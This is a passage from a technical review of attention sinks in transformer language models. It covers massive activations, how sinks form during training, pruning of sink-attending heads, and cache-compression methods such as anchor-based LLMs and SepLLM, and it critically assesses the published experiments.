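Gu and colleagues also gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero, and the sink moved from the first token to that key. When they made the value vector long instead, the sink moved back to the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the main sink in some heads after a similar addition. Still, the experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that training favours a sink that adds little to the output.

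Some sinks do contribute to the attention output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a two-layer model trained on a task that required sending the same information to every token. The model developed a sink whose value vector was as long as those of ordinary content tokens. This "broadcast" sink is close to what the anchor-token account describes, but the beginning token of a causal model could at most broadcast a constant.

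Heads can also be inactive without attending to the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared twelve ways to find heads that can be switched off without harm. On average, more than 12% of heads were inactive, and the usual criteria missed inactive heads amounting to 7% of all heads. The size of a head's output indicated inactivity more reliably than its attention weights did.

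### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they let many heads do nothing, which slows "over-mixing". Attention repeatedly averages the hidden states of different tokens, and over-mixing occurs when those states become too similar to tell apart, which can happen with enough layers or a long enough text.

Their argument starts from how much a small change to token i can affect the final hidden state of token j. They prove an upper limit of the form

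Cᴸ × Σ (product of the attention weights along a path)

where L is the number of layers, C is the most that any layer can amplify a change, and the sum runs over all the paths by which information can get from i to j. Each weight is a total over heads, with a small extra term for steps that stay on the same token. If a path has two steps with weights of 0.3, it contributes 0.09. If the beginning token then takes 80% of the attention and the other weights shrink in proportion, each step has a weight of 0.06 and the path contributes 0.0036, which is 25 times less. This is only a limit, and the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word would change them too.

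To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the hidden states of other tokens changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the beginning token. However, a model that always had this token in training may work poorly without it for other reasons. In their own training experiments, removing a beginning token that had always come first raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma test therefore can't show whether the effect spread further because of over-mixing or because the model broke down more generally.

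The theory also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but different text lengths. Those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, and all of them predicted text about equally well. But the no-op explanation makes the same prediction, because a head needs a stronger sink to have little effect in a longer text, even if over-mixing isn't a problem. In the example above, the beginning token got 95% of the attention against three irrelevant words. Against 300 irrelevant words with the same scores, it would get only 15%, and its score would have to rise from 4 to 8.6 to get back to 95%.

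Evidence is mixed on whether larger models give the beginning token more attention. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in the Llama 3.1 models that gave the beginning token more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five older model families, using a threshold of 30%, and found a clear increase only in Pythia. Larger models also have more heads, so they may have more that aren't needed for any given text.

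The over-mixing and no-op explanations are compatible, since a head that adds almost nothing also mixes almost nothing. The evidence for the no-op explanation is more direct, because researchers can measure the value vectors and change the softmax. It is harder to establish whether models learn sinks to prevent over-mixing.

### When sinks form in training

Gu and colleagues trained their 60-million-parameter models for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Sinks were absent at first, appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and then became more common. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, delayed them and left fewer at the end. Sinks never formed when there was too little training data, but batch size made no difference.

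The table gives the share of heads with a sink at the first token in some of these models. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls a model's parameters towards zero.

| Training condition | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|
| Standard (weight decay 0.1) | 18.2% |
| No weight decay | 15.2% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.1% |
| Weight decay 5 | 0.01% |
| No explicit information about position | 20.4% |
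| Random first token in every training text | 27.0% |
| Random first and second tokens | 2.0% (14.1% at the second token) |

Weight decay of 5 also ruined the model's predictions, so the absence of sinks there is weak evidence. The result without position information is more useful because it shows that sinks can form without an explicit signal marking which token is first. The causal mask already makes the first token different from the rest. Randomising the first token increased the number of sinks, which is hard to explain if heads attend to it for its meaning.

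Xiao and colleagues suggest that the sink forms at the start because every later token can attend to the first one, so training can easily make it the token they all attend to. That may explain why the sink develops during training, but in a trained model, being first isn't enough to make a token a sink. When Gu and colleagues gave models a single token repeated over and over, the first-token sinks in Mistral and Llama models disappeared. These models encode only relative position, so every copy has the same hidden state as the first and attracts equal attention. In GPT2-XL, which adds a different position vector to each token, 62% of heads still had a sink.

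*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) instead moved the beginning token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the token became a sink from layer 1 on, even at position 16. The paper argues that a token attracts attention when it does not mix different values together. The first token never does, because it can attend only to itself. To test this, the paper inserted a different word into a sequence of repeated words, such as "cat" among copies of "home". The different word and the token after it received less attention than the repeated ones. The trend was clear in three models and weaker in Mistral-7B, and the attention maps of Pythia-1B were consistent with it. If the hypothesis is right, the first token attracts attention partly because it has aggregated nothing from other tokens, which is the opposite of what the anchor-token account proposes for other tokens.

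Attention sinks can form without a special beginning token. In experiments by Barbero and colleagues, models trained without one formed sinks at whatever word came first, in 65% of heads. Models that always started with the same special token had sinks in 91% of heads, but when the researchers removed that token, the sinks disappeared instead of moving to the next word.

### Removing the heads that attend to it

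The collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw is compatible with the finding by Sok and colleagues that models do almost as well on multiple-choice tests without the heads that attend most to the beginning token. Removing a head is different from removing the token it attends to. In the worked example, removing the head changes its contribution from a vector of length 0.22 to zero, while removing the beginning token changes it to a vector of length 2.83.

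Sok and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to the beginning token on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They then set the highest-ranked heads' part of the output matrix to zero, except in the first and last layers, and did not retrain the model. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model must solve in writing. The maths results are all for a pruning ratio of 12.5%.

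| Model | Pruning ratio, multiple choice | Multiple choice, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 49.1% → 44.5% |

The method had a higher multiple-choice average than two others that choose heads by the size of their weights or activations. For Gemma-3-12B, the better of those two scored only 57.3%. But Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy on maths, which means many of the removed heads were useful for that task. Perplexity also rose from 7.7 to 20.6 in Llama-3.1-8B with 25% of heads removed, while one of the other methods kept it at 10.8.

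One likely reason is that the ranking came from MMLU, which was also one of the eight tests. A head that is idle on exam questions may be active on other text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that switching off one head made a model much worse at predicting code from GitHub but had little effect on Wikipedia articles. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B would also look idle in a test without apostrophes.

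Removing heads that attended strongly to the beginning token tended to have little effect on accuracy in the deeper layers of all three models that Sok and colleagues examined head by head. But in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing some heads with high attention scores for that token did lower accuracy.

### Letting the beginning token see the prompt

If later tokens attend to the beginning token anyway, that token could be a convenient place to store information about the prompt. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BOS Summary* by changing one row of the causal mask.

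The change requires no retraining and applies only while the model processes the prompt. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and the chosen layer is the tenth. The first nine layers run normally. In the tenth, the beginning token can attend to all 500 tokens instead of only itself, so it receives a weighted average of their values, which the model adds to the token's hidden state. From the eleventh layer on, the token's keys and values depend on the prompt. They stay in the cache during generation, which uses the ordinary mask.

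In ordinary training, the beginning token's query has no effect, because the token can attend only to itself and that weight is always 1. Training therefore does not optimize this query to pick out the important parts of a prompt, so it isn't obvious that using it for that purpose should work.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether they could match the new state to its prompt. For each of 500 image questions, they compared the state with the average hidden state of the other tokens in every prompt. The closest match was the right prompt up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, depending on the layer, compared with 0.2% by chance. The beginning token now aggregates at least enough information to tell prompts apart.

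They tested four vision-language models and two text models on four benchmarks each. The table compares accuracy with and without the change on two of these, M3CoT (image questions that need several steps of reasoning) and MathQA (maths problems in text). Both conditions used the same instruction to reason step by step. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary mask | BOS Summary |
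|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | M3CoT | 63.0 ± 2.3% | 65.1 ± 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | M3CoT | 65.9 ± 1.5% | 68.1 ± 0.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | M3CoT | 49.4 ± 2.8% | 51.7 ± 2.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | M3CoT | 59.6 ± 2.9% | 61.1 ± 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 61.2 ± 1.2% | 64.4 ± 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | MathQA | 70.1 ± 2.0% | 77.3 ± 1.4% |

Averaged over four benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Three of the four gains on M3CoT are smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary runs, so none is convincing by itself, though all four go in the same direction. The two gains on MathQA are clearer, but a rival method that only rescales attention to the first token reached 76.4 ± 1.8% with Gemma-3-12B, so most of that model's gain may not depend on giving the token any information. On QuAC, a test of answering questions in a conversation, both text models did best when they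 answered directly, without the change or the instruction to reason.

Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, and reported results on the rest. Accuracy was similar across many of each model's layers, so the gains probably don't depend on a lucky choice of layer.

Giving the beginning token information about the prompt also reduced attention to it in all five settings measured, by between 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of that attention moved to the image in the Gemma models, and almost all of it moved to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL-8B. This fits the no-op explanation, since a token whose value varies with the prompt is a worse place to put surplus attention.

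The fall in attention doesn't predict the benefit. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest fall and the largest average gain, while Qwen3-VL-8B had by far the largest fall and a gain of only 1.4 points. Models may do better because they use the information in the beginning token, because they attend more to the prompt itself, or both. Replacing the token's new state with one from a different prompt would help separate these effects.

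## How a token's hidden state comes to attract attention

A token attracts attention when its key matches the queries of many other tokens, and its key is computed from its hidden state. In many language models, the first token's hidden state contains a few numbers thousands of times larger than the rest. The hidden states of some full stops and line breaks do too. These large numbers explain much of how vertical stripes arise in attention maps, and they limit how much such a token can pass on about its context.

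### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these numbers massive activations. A value qualifies if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden states in that layer. A short input to Llama-2-7B produces some 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four are massive. In one case the four were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. In this model, massive activations occur in only two of the hidden state's 4,096 coordinates, whatever the text. They appear abruptly in the output of the second layer and hardly change until layer 30 of 32.

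To learn what these values do, the researchers changed them in the layer where they first appear. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
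| Set to their mean over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. The models therefore need the massive activations, but only as constants that carry no information about the text. The test is weaker evidence about the tokens that contain them, because it left every other coordinate unchanged. Replacing a token's entire hidden state with an average can do real damage, as Tigges and colleagues found with commas.

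### From a large number to a constant key

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations lead to attention in Llama and Qwen models. The process starts in an early feed-forward network. In these models, the network computes two linear projections of its input, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU and multiplies the two together. For the affected tokens, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so the output is roughly quadratic in the input. In a few output coordinates, a single direction s accounts for nearly all of it:

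outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h̃)² = λₖ d cos²θ

Here h̃ is the token's normalised hidden state, of length √d; θ is the angle between h̃ and s; and λₖ is the gain of coordinate k. (The paper's last step gives √d cos θ, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) With d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024λₖ, while a cosine of 0.05 gives about 10λₖ. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same direction, so they grow together in fixed proportions. The four values from Llama-2-7B fit this, since 2,622 is about 1.7 times 1,547 and 802 is about 1.7 times 477.

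The large values persist because each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Later blocks usually add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the large values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, block 4 of 64 creates the large values and block 62 removes them.

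Before each attention block, the model normalises every hidden state h:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

RMSNorm limits the magnitude of each coordinate to at most √d, which is 64 in Llama-2-7B. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor, but the key, query and value matrices can absorb these factors. The invented hidden states below have four coordinates, so √d is 2.

| Token | Before normalisation | Length | After normalisation |
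|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (800, −600, 3, 1) | 1,000 | (1.600, −1.200, 0.006, 0.002) |
| Full stop | (400, −300, −2, 4) | 500 | (1.600, −1.200, −0.008, 0.016) |
| Ordinary word | (1, −0.5, 3, 1) | 3.35 | (0.596, −0.298, 1.789, 0.596) |

The first two tokens differed in every coordinate, but after normalisation they are almost the same. The first token and the ordinary word both had a third coordinate of 3, but the first token's is now about 300 times smaller than the word's. In Llama-2-7B, the normalised states of such tokens have cosine similarities close to 1.

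The key matrix then turns these states into keys. If w₁ and w₂ are its rows for the two large coordinates, the first token and the full stop both get a key of about

k ≈ 1.6w₁ − 1.2w₂

This key is nearly the same in every prompt, so training can adjust a head's queries to match it. In heads with sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. A weak match can be enough. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens tended to be negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. If one such token scores 1 and 50 others score −4, it gets about 75% of the attention.

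### Which tokens trigger the process

The first token reliably triggers massive activations because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. The first attention block therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, and training can make the result point along s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary item in first position in each of seven models. In every model, at least 98% of the items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did in other positions.

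Some delimiters develop much like a first token, even though they appear later. Their normalised states are unusually large in the early layers, so in several heads they attend mostly to themselves and therefore mix little with other tokens. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* traces sinks to this lack of mixing and also links it to massive activations.

Models differ in which tokens are affected, as Sun, Chen and colleagues found.

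| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama-2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | Llama-2-7B |
| First token, delimiters and words such as "and", "from" and "of" | Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Self-attention alone does not explain why only the first full stop or line break develops an unusual hidden state in Llama-2-7B. In Mixtral, the tokens with such states were mostly near the start of the text, even when it was 4,096 tokens long. Most full stops in a long text may therefore have ordinary hidden states, in which case the discussion of constant keys below would not apply to them.

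The delimiters this explanation does apply to attract attention later because they took in little from their context earlier, which fits poorly with the anchor-token account. Sun, Chen and colleagues offer another conjecture that also runs against that account. They suggest that models use delimiters for this purpose because delimiters carry little meaning, and that the first layers may move whatever meaning they have to other tokens beforehand.

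### A repeated word as a test

If a token attracts attention because it has mixed with nothing else, a token that mixes only with copies of itself should attract attention too. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that open normally and then repeat one word hundreds of times. Models often fail at this kind of repetition and drift into unrelated text.

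Llama-2-7B detects the first token in its first layer, where heads tend to attend from each token to any token unlike itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state ends up in a separate region. One neuron in the first feed-forward network perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. In the second layer's feed-forward network, two "sink neurons" respond to this difference and add very large values to the hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the amplification in the same network.

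A long run of identical words makes the detection fail. Suppose three other tokens precede the run and every token gets equal attention. At the first copy, those three tokens receive 75% of the attention. At the 500th copy they receive 0.6%, and the rest goes to identical value vectors, whose average is that same vector. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run grows, the last copy's hidden state converges to the one the word would have on its own.

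It took 450 copies of a word to produce a sink in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. In the attention maps of Llama-1 and Llama-2, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. Switching off the sink neurons made the hidden states of both the first token and the repeated words much smaller, so the same neurons are involved in both.

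The result isn't universal, since repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no sink in Llama-2, and the first layer behaved differently in the other models. Where it occurs, it is a clear example of attraction without aggregation. The thousandth "the" attracts far more attention than the first, even though it contains less information about the opening of the prompt.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

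GPT-2 reaches a similar result in another way. Unlike Llama, it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector, and it adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query in a head. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, expanded the attention score into its separate terms and found that one of them is unusually large for the first token:

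Δⱼ = b · (xⱼ W)

where b is the query bias, xⱼ the hidden state of the attended token and W the key matrix. Nothing in Δⱼ depends on the attending token, so it raises the first token's score equally for every query. It is large because the first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into a state with a few massive values, and these lie in the coordinates where b and W together have the most effect.

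The test used 300 texts (reviews, maths problems and code), each 40 tokens long. Before any changes, tokens in the second half of the text gave 56% of their attention to the first position. The table shows how much of that remained after each change.

| Change | Attention remaining |
|---|---|
| Query bias removed | 44.7% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 3.0% |
| Processed position vectors of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 6.2% |
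| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 99.0% |
| First token's own embedding removed | 99.7% |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 50.3% |
| Key weights zeroed at the three massive coordinates | 65.2% |
| Key weights zeroed at three random coordinates | 100.0% |

Here the token's position matters, not its identity. The massive coordinates account for only part of the effect, since nearly two thirds of the attention remains without their key weights. Skipping every feed-forward network is also a drastic change that could reduce the sink for other reasons.

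In both accounts, a feed-forward network creates a few large values and the key matrix uses them. But in GPT-2, a learned position vector triggers these values, and the key aligns largely with a fixed bias. Llama models have neither the position vector nor the bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single part of their circuit is necessary, because models without that part still develop sinks.

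Massive activations are also unnecessary, at least during training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens. The table gives each version's share of heads with a sink, largest activation and perplexity.

| Training condition | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
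| Output of each block also normalised | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced with a function that squashes each coordinate separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 on | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Keys with 8 entries instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |

The second and third models kept their sinks with much smaller activations, while the fourth had enormous activations and few sinks. The fourth model's result supports the geometric explanation, because a key with only eight entries has few dimensions in which to separate sinks from ordinary tokens, though that model also made worse predictions.

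A trained model that uses massive activations to produce attention sinks can't easily switch to another method, even though other models form sinks without them. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first feed-forward network's contribution to the beginning token in Llama-3-8B. The massive activations disappeared, and the share of heads with a sink at that token fell from between 85% and 100% to zero.

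### What a nearly constant token can pass on

A token's value vector is computed from the same normalised state as its key. If that state barely changes from one text to another, the token can pass little information about the text to later tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked this in Llama-2-7B with the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", in which "Summer" and the first full stop have massive activations. Together, these two tokens contributed almost the same vector to the attention output at every later position. The contribution was also very similar for other inputs, which is stronger evidence than the similarity within one input, where all later positions use the same two value vectors.

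A nearly constant hidden state can still carry some context. Suppose a full stop in Llama-2-7B has massive values of 802 and 477, with a combined length of 933. If its other coordinates have a typical size of 0.4, a guess based on the published magnitudes, their combined length is about 26. After normalisation, the part that can vary with context is then about 36 times smaller than in an ordinary token. A later token that gives this full stop half of its attention would receive about as much context-dependent information from it as from an ordinary token given 1.4% of its attention. This is a rough estimate and not an upper limit, because the value matrix could amplify the small coordinates.

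The massive values in the full stop's hidden state also interfere with how it gathers information from other tokens. Its query depends on the same normalised state, so the query is nearly constant too and can't adapt to the text. Attention can still add varied information to the full stop, because the value vectors of other tokens vary.

The token keeps the information it already held, because normalisation applies only to the copy of the hidden state that enters each block. The small coordinates remain in the hidden state itself, and a separately trained decoder can rescale them. McCoy and colleagues could therefore in principle have recovered a sentence from a full stop even if later tokens received almost none of the sentence's information through attention.

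### Evidence that some sinks carry context

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also studied "compression valleys", the middle layers in which a text's hidden states appear to shrink to a few dominant directions. They stacked the hidden states of all tokens into a matrix and calculated an entropy from its singular values. This entropy is low when one direction dominates. Across six models, it fell in the same layers where the beginning token's hidden state became very large. A single very large hidden state is enough to lower the entropy, so the drop doesn't show that the beginning token absorbs the text.

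They prove that the square of the largest singular value is at least

M + αR

where M is the squared length of the beginning token's hidden state, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α measures how closely the others align with it. Take 100 other tokens with a squared length of 100 each, so that R is 10,000, and let M be 1,000,000. Even if α is zero, one direction accounts for 99% of the total, and the entropy is at most 0.15 bits, compared with 6.7 bits if 101 directions were equally strong. The other 100 states could be exactly as distinct as before. In the models they measured, αR was small compared with M.

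In their theory of how information flows through a model, tokens mix broadly in roughly the first fifth of the layers, and strong sinks then appear in the middle layers. This resembles the anchor-token account, but they interpret attention to the sinks as a way of halting the mixing, while the anchor-token account explains it as retrieval.

In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) accept the earlier explanations for the first token but make a stronger case for sinks that appear later in a text. In their "catch, tag, release" account, a sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens and adds the same vector, or tag, to each of them. Deeper layers then use the tag to identify the group.

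The paper proves that the mechanism can work in a two-layer model whose task is to average the numbers after a separator. Given 7, 9, a separator, 2 and 4, the answer is 3. In the first layer, 2 and 4 attend to the separator and receive a tag, which is a very large value in one coordinate. In the second layer, the last token attends evenly to every tagged token except the separator, which gives the average. The separator usefully marks a boundary, but it doesn't summarise what came before, because its tag would be the same if 7 and 9 were any other numbers.

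Evidence from a real model is weaker. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, tokens clustered according to which of two sinks they attended to, and similar clusters appeared in layer 17. Clusters in the head's own output are almost inevitable, because tokens that attend to the same place receive the same value vector. The clusters in layer 17 might form simply because neighbouring tokens share a topic. Zhang, Khan and Papyan also compared three ways of compressing the model by half. The method that best preserved the sinks also gained most from worked examples in the prompt, but the methods differ in other respects, so the sinks may not be the reason.

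A revised version, *Attention Sinks*, reports that probes can recover information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true, which would mean the tags do more than mark a boundary. One could test whether the model uses this information by replacing the value vector of a sink in a true statement with that of a sink in a false one.

Researchers have made such replacements in image models. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found two groups of sinks in DINOv2, which has no causal mask. The first group has very short value vectors, and setting these to zero hardly affected the final hidden states. The second group has value vectors of normal length, and removing their contribution mattered. Replacing their values with those of other sinks did much less damage than using values from ordinary tokens, which suggests that much of what they supply is common to many sinks. Sun, Chen and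 colleagues had earlier tested registers, extra tokens in some image models whose inventors thought they might collect information about the whole image. Fixing every register at its average over 10,000 images left the largest model's accuracy at 87.0%.

Language models also have sinks with long value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that uses attention to sinks, mostly those with long value vectors, to detect false statements. But a long value vector can be the same in every context, so its length doesn't show that it carries information about the context.

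The best candidates may be sinks that form late. Across 11 model families, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found tokens that become sinks mainly in the middle layers, receive less attention than the beginning token and often stop being sinks after some layers. These tokens have many more layers to gather information before they attract attention than early sinks do. It is unknown whether they pass any of it on, and the paper leaves open how they affect generated text.

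## What survives when only anchor tokens are kept

If the anchor-token account is correct, a model should work almost as well after everything but the anchors is deleted from its cache. Wang and colleagues tested this directly on the label words in few-shot prompts. Later researchers tested it on ordinary text, often after retraining the model.

An unmodified model that still works when only its full stops are kept must already store something useful there. If the model works only after retraining, then training can make full stops hold a summary, but the original model may never have used them that way.

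### Training a model to rely on anchors

In *Anchor-based Large Language Models*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) adopted Wang and colleagues' idea but noted that most text has no label words. They made the last token of each sentence the anchor because no earlier token can attend to the whole sentence.

The modified causal mask lets an ordinary token attend to the earlier tokens of its own sentence and to the anchors of previous sentences. An anchor can attend only to its own sentence. For the text "Cats sleep. Dogs bark. Birds", the mask works as follows.

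| Attending token | Tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|
| First full stop | Cats, sleep, itself |
| Dogs | First full stop, itself |
| bark | First full stop, Dogs, itself |
| Second full stop | Dogs, bark, itself |
| Birds | Both full stops, itself |

Once the model has processed the second full stop, no later token can attend to "Dogs" or "bark", so the software deletes their keys and values. The second full stop can still receive information about the cats, but only indirectly. "Dogs" gets it from the first full stop in one layer, and the second full stop gets it from "Dogs" in a later one.

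Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with this mask on about 1 billion tokens. One version used the full stops already in the text as anchors, and the other added a new token after every sentence. They tested both on eight question-answering benchmarks, with five worked examples per prompt. Together, the five examples averaged 334 tokens. Keeping only the full stops reduced this to 32, and keeping one added anchor per example reduced it to five.

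| Model | No examples | Examples in full | Only the examples' anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, not retrained | 65.8% | 69.1% | 52.1% |
| Retrained, full stops as anchors | 64.6% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Retrained, added anchors | 65.1% | 68.5% | 67.5% |

Pang and colleagues report an accuracy loss of about 1.5%, but the full examples raised accuracy by only three or four points. In the model with added anchors, the full examples raised accuracy by 3.4 points and their anchors alone raised it by 2.4, so the anchors preserved about 70% of the benefit. Full stops used as anchors preserved about 30%.

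The unmodified model did worse with the anchors than with no examples. If the anchors had only lacked information, we might expect a score close to 65.8%, so the mask must also have disrupted the model in some other way. The published mask makes no exception for the beginning token, and Xiao and colleagues had shown that Llama-2 models predict text badly without it. The drop of 17 points therefore overstates how much information the anchors lacked.

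In Pang and colleagues' results, the unmodified model lost 27.6 points of accuracy on BoolQ, the yes/no benchmark with the longest examples, and 31.1 on SciQ, a science exam. After retraining, both versions lost less on BoolQ than on most of the other benchmarks. These figures don't support their claim that accuracy fell most on BoolQ, or their conclusion that longer texts lose more information.

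The position of the anchors mattered a great deal. When the researchers inserted the added anchor every ten tokens instead of after each example, average accuracy fell to 57.6%, even though the cache held several times as many anchors. Random positions gave 57.8%. The model had only seen anchors at the ends of sentences, so the drop reflects what it had learned and doesn't necessarily mean that sentence ends are the best place to store information.

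Translation from German to English was harder. The original model scored 83.1 for quality, and the retrained models scored 81.6 and 82.4 with full attention. Their scores fell to 78.5 and 78.0 when they kept only the anchors of the German text, and recovered to about 80 when the full German text stayed in the cache. A translation depends on every word of its source, whereas a worked example can help even if the model retains little of it.

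*LightThinker* (2025), which compresses a model's reasoning as it goes along, suggests it may be a weakness of this design that the anchor's hidden state has to both summarize the past and predict the next word. *LightThinker* uses separate tokens for the two jobs and lets the compressing tokens attend to the question and to earlier summaries.

### SepLLM without training

In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined attention maps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that commas, full stops and line breaks received more attention than nouns and verbs. They inferred that these separators contain a compressed version of the text between them. This was a guess, since a token can receive a lot of attention without storing information about other tokens, but they then tested it without retraining the model.

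SepLLM lets each token attend to three groups: the first few tokens of the text, all earlier separators, and the *n* tokens immediately before it. It deletes everything else from the cache. Keeping the first tokens avoids the collapse that Xiao and colleagues described. The table shows results on GSM8K, with eight worked examples per prompt, and on MMLU, with five. Every version that deletes text keeps the first three tokens.

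| Other tokens kept | Share of cache (GSM8K) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Last 256 and all separators | 47.4% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| Last 256 and every fourth token | 49.1% | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| Last 380 | 47.5% | 70.9% | 63.4% |
| Last 256 | 26.0% | 69.7% | 62.1% |

Separators were clearly more useful than the same number of other tokens. Keeping four types of separator instead of nine still gave 76.7% accuracy on GSM8K, but keeping only two lowered it to 70.7% and shrank the cache by only another 1.5 percentage points. Choosing tokens by the attention they receive, as H2O does, worked nearly as well as keeping all separators, scoring 76.3% with a cache of the same size.

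This is better evidence about ordinary models than the retraining experiments, but the test was mild. A GSM8K question and most of its solution usually fit into 256 tokens, so the model could attend directly to the numbers it had to calculate with. It needed the separators only for the worked examples earlier in the prompt, and it got almost 70% of the questions right without the separators.

The separators may also have helped for a reason unrelated to their content. Heads that normally put surplus attention on commas and line breaks have to put it elsewhere when those tokens disappear. To test this, one could keep the separators but replace their keys and values with those from unrelated worked examples. If accuracy stayed near 77%, the model would need the separators themselves and not the information they hold about these particular examples.

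Chen and colleagues also report a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. SepLLM usually found it, which Chen and colleagues take as proof that the separators had stored the sentence. But in the Llama-3 test, the first two and last two layers had full attention, and the other layers kept the latest 2,048 tokens. The model could have attended directly to the hidden sentence in those four layers.

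### SepLLM with training

Chen and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with the SepLLM mask, using the Pythia-160M design and about 300 billion tokens of text. The table shows results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Tokens available during training | Share of cache | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 34.8 | 33.3% |
| First tokens and last 64 | 15.3% | 44.0 | 26.7% |
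| The same, plus separators | 25.4% | 40.1 | 29.0% |
| First tokens, last 128 and separators | 32.3% | 30.2 | 33.2% |

Adding separators helped, but it also enlarged the cache by two thirds, so some of the gain may come from having more tokens. Doubling the number of recent tokens helped more. The comparison did not include a version with 128 recent tokens and no separators, so it can't show how much the separators contributed to the last result.

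Much less training was enough to adapt an existing model. After 200 steps with the new mask, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.6% on GSM8K, compared with 77.3% for the original. The base version needed 500 steps and rose from 54.4% to 56.0%. This quick adaptation suggests that the model's separators already held much of the information it needed. However, the original models did not get the extra training, which might have raised their scores too.

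### Names and numbers

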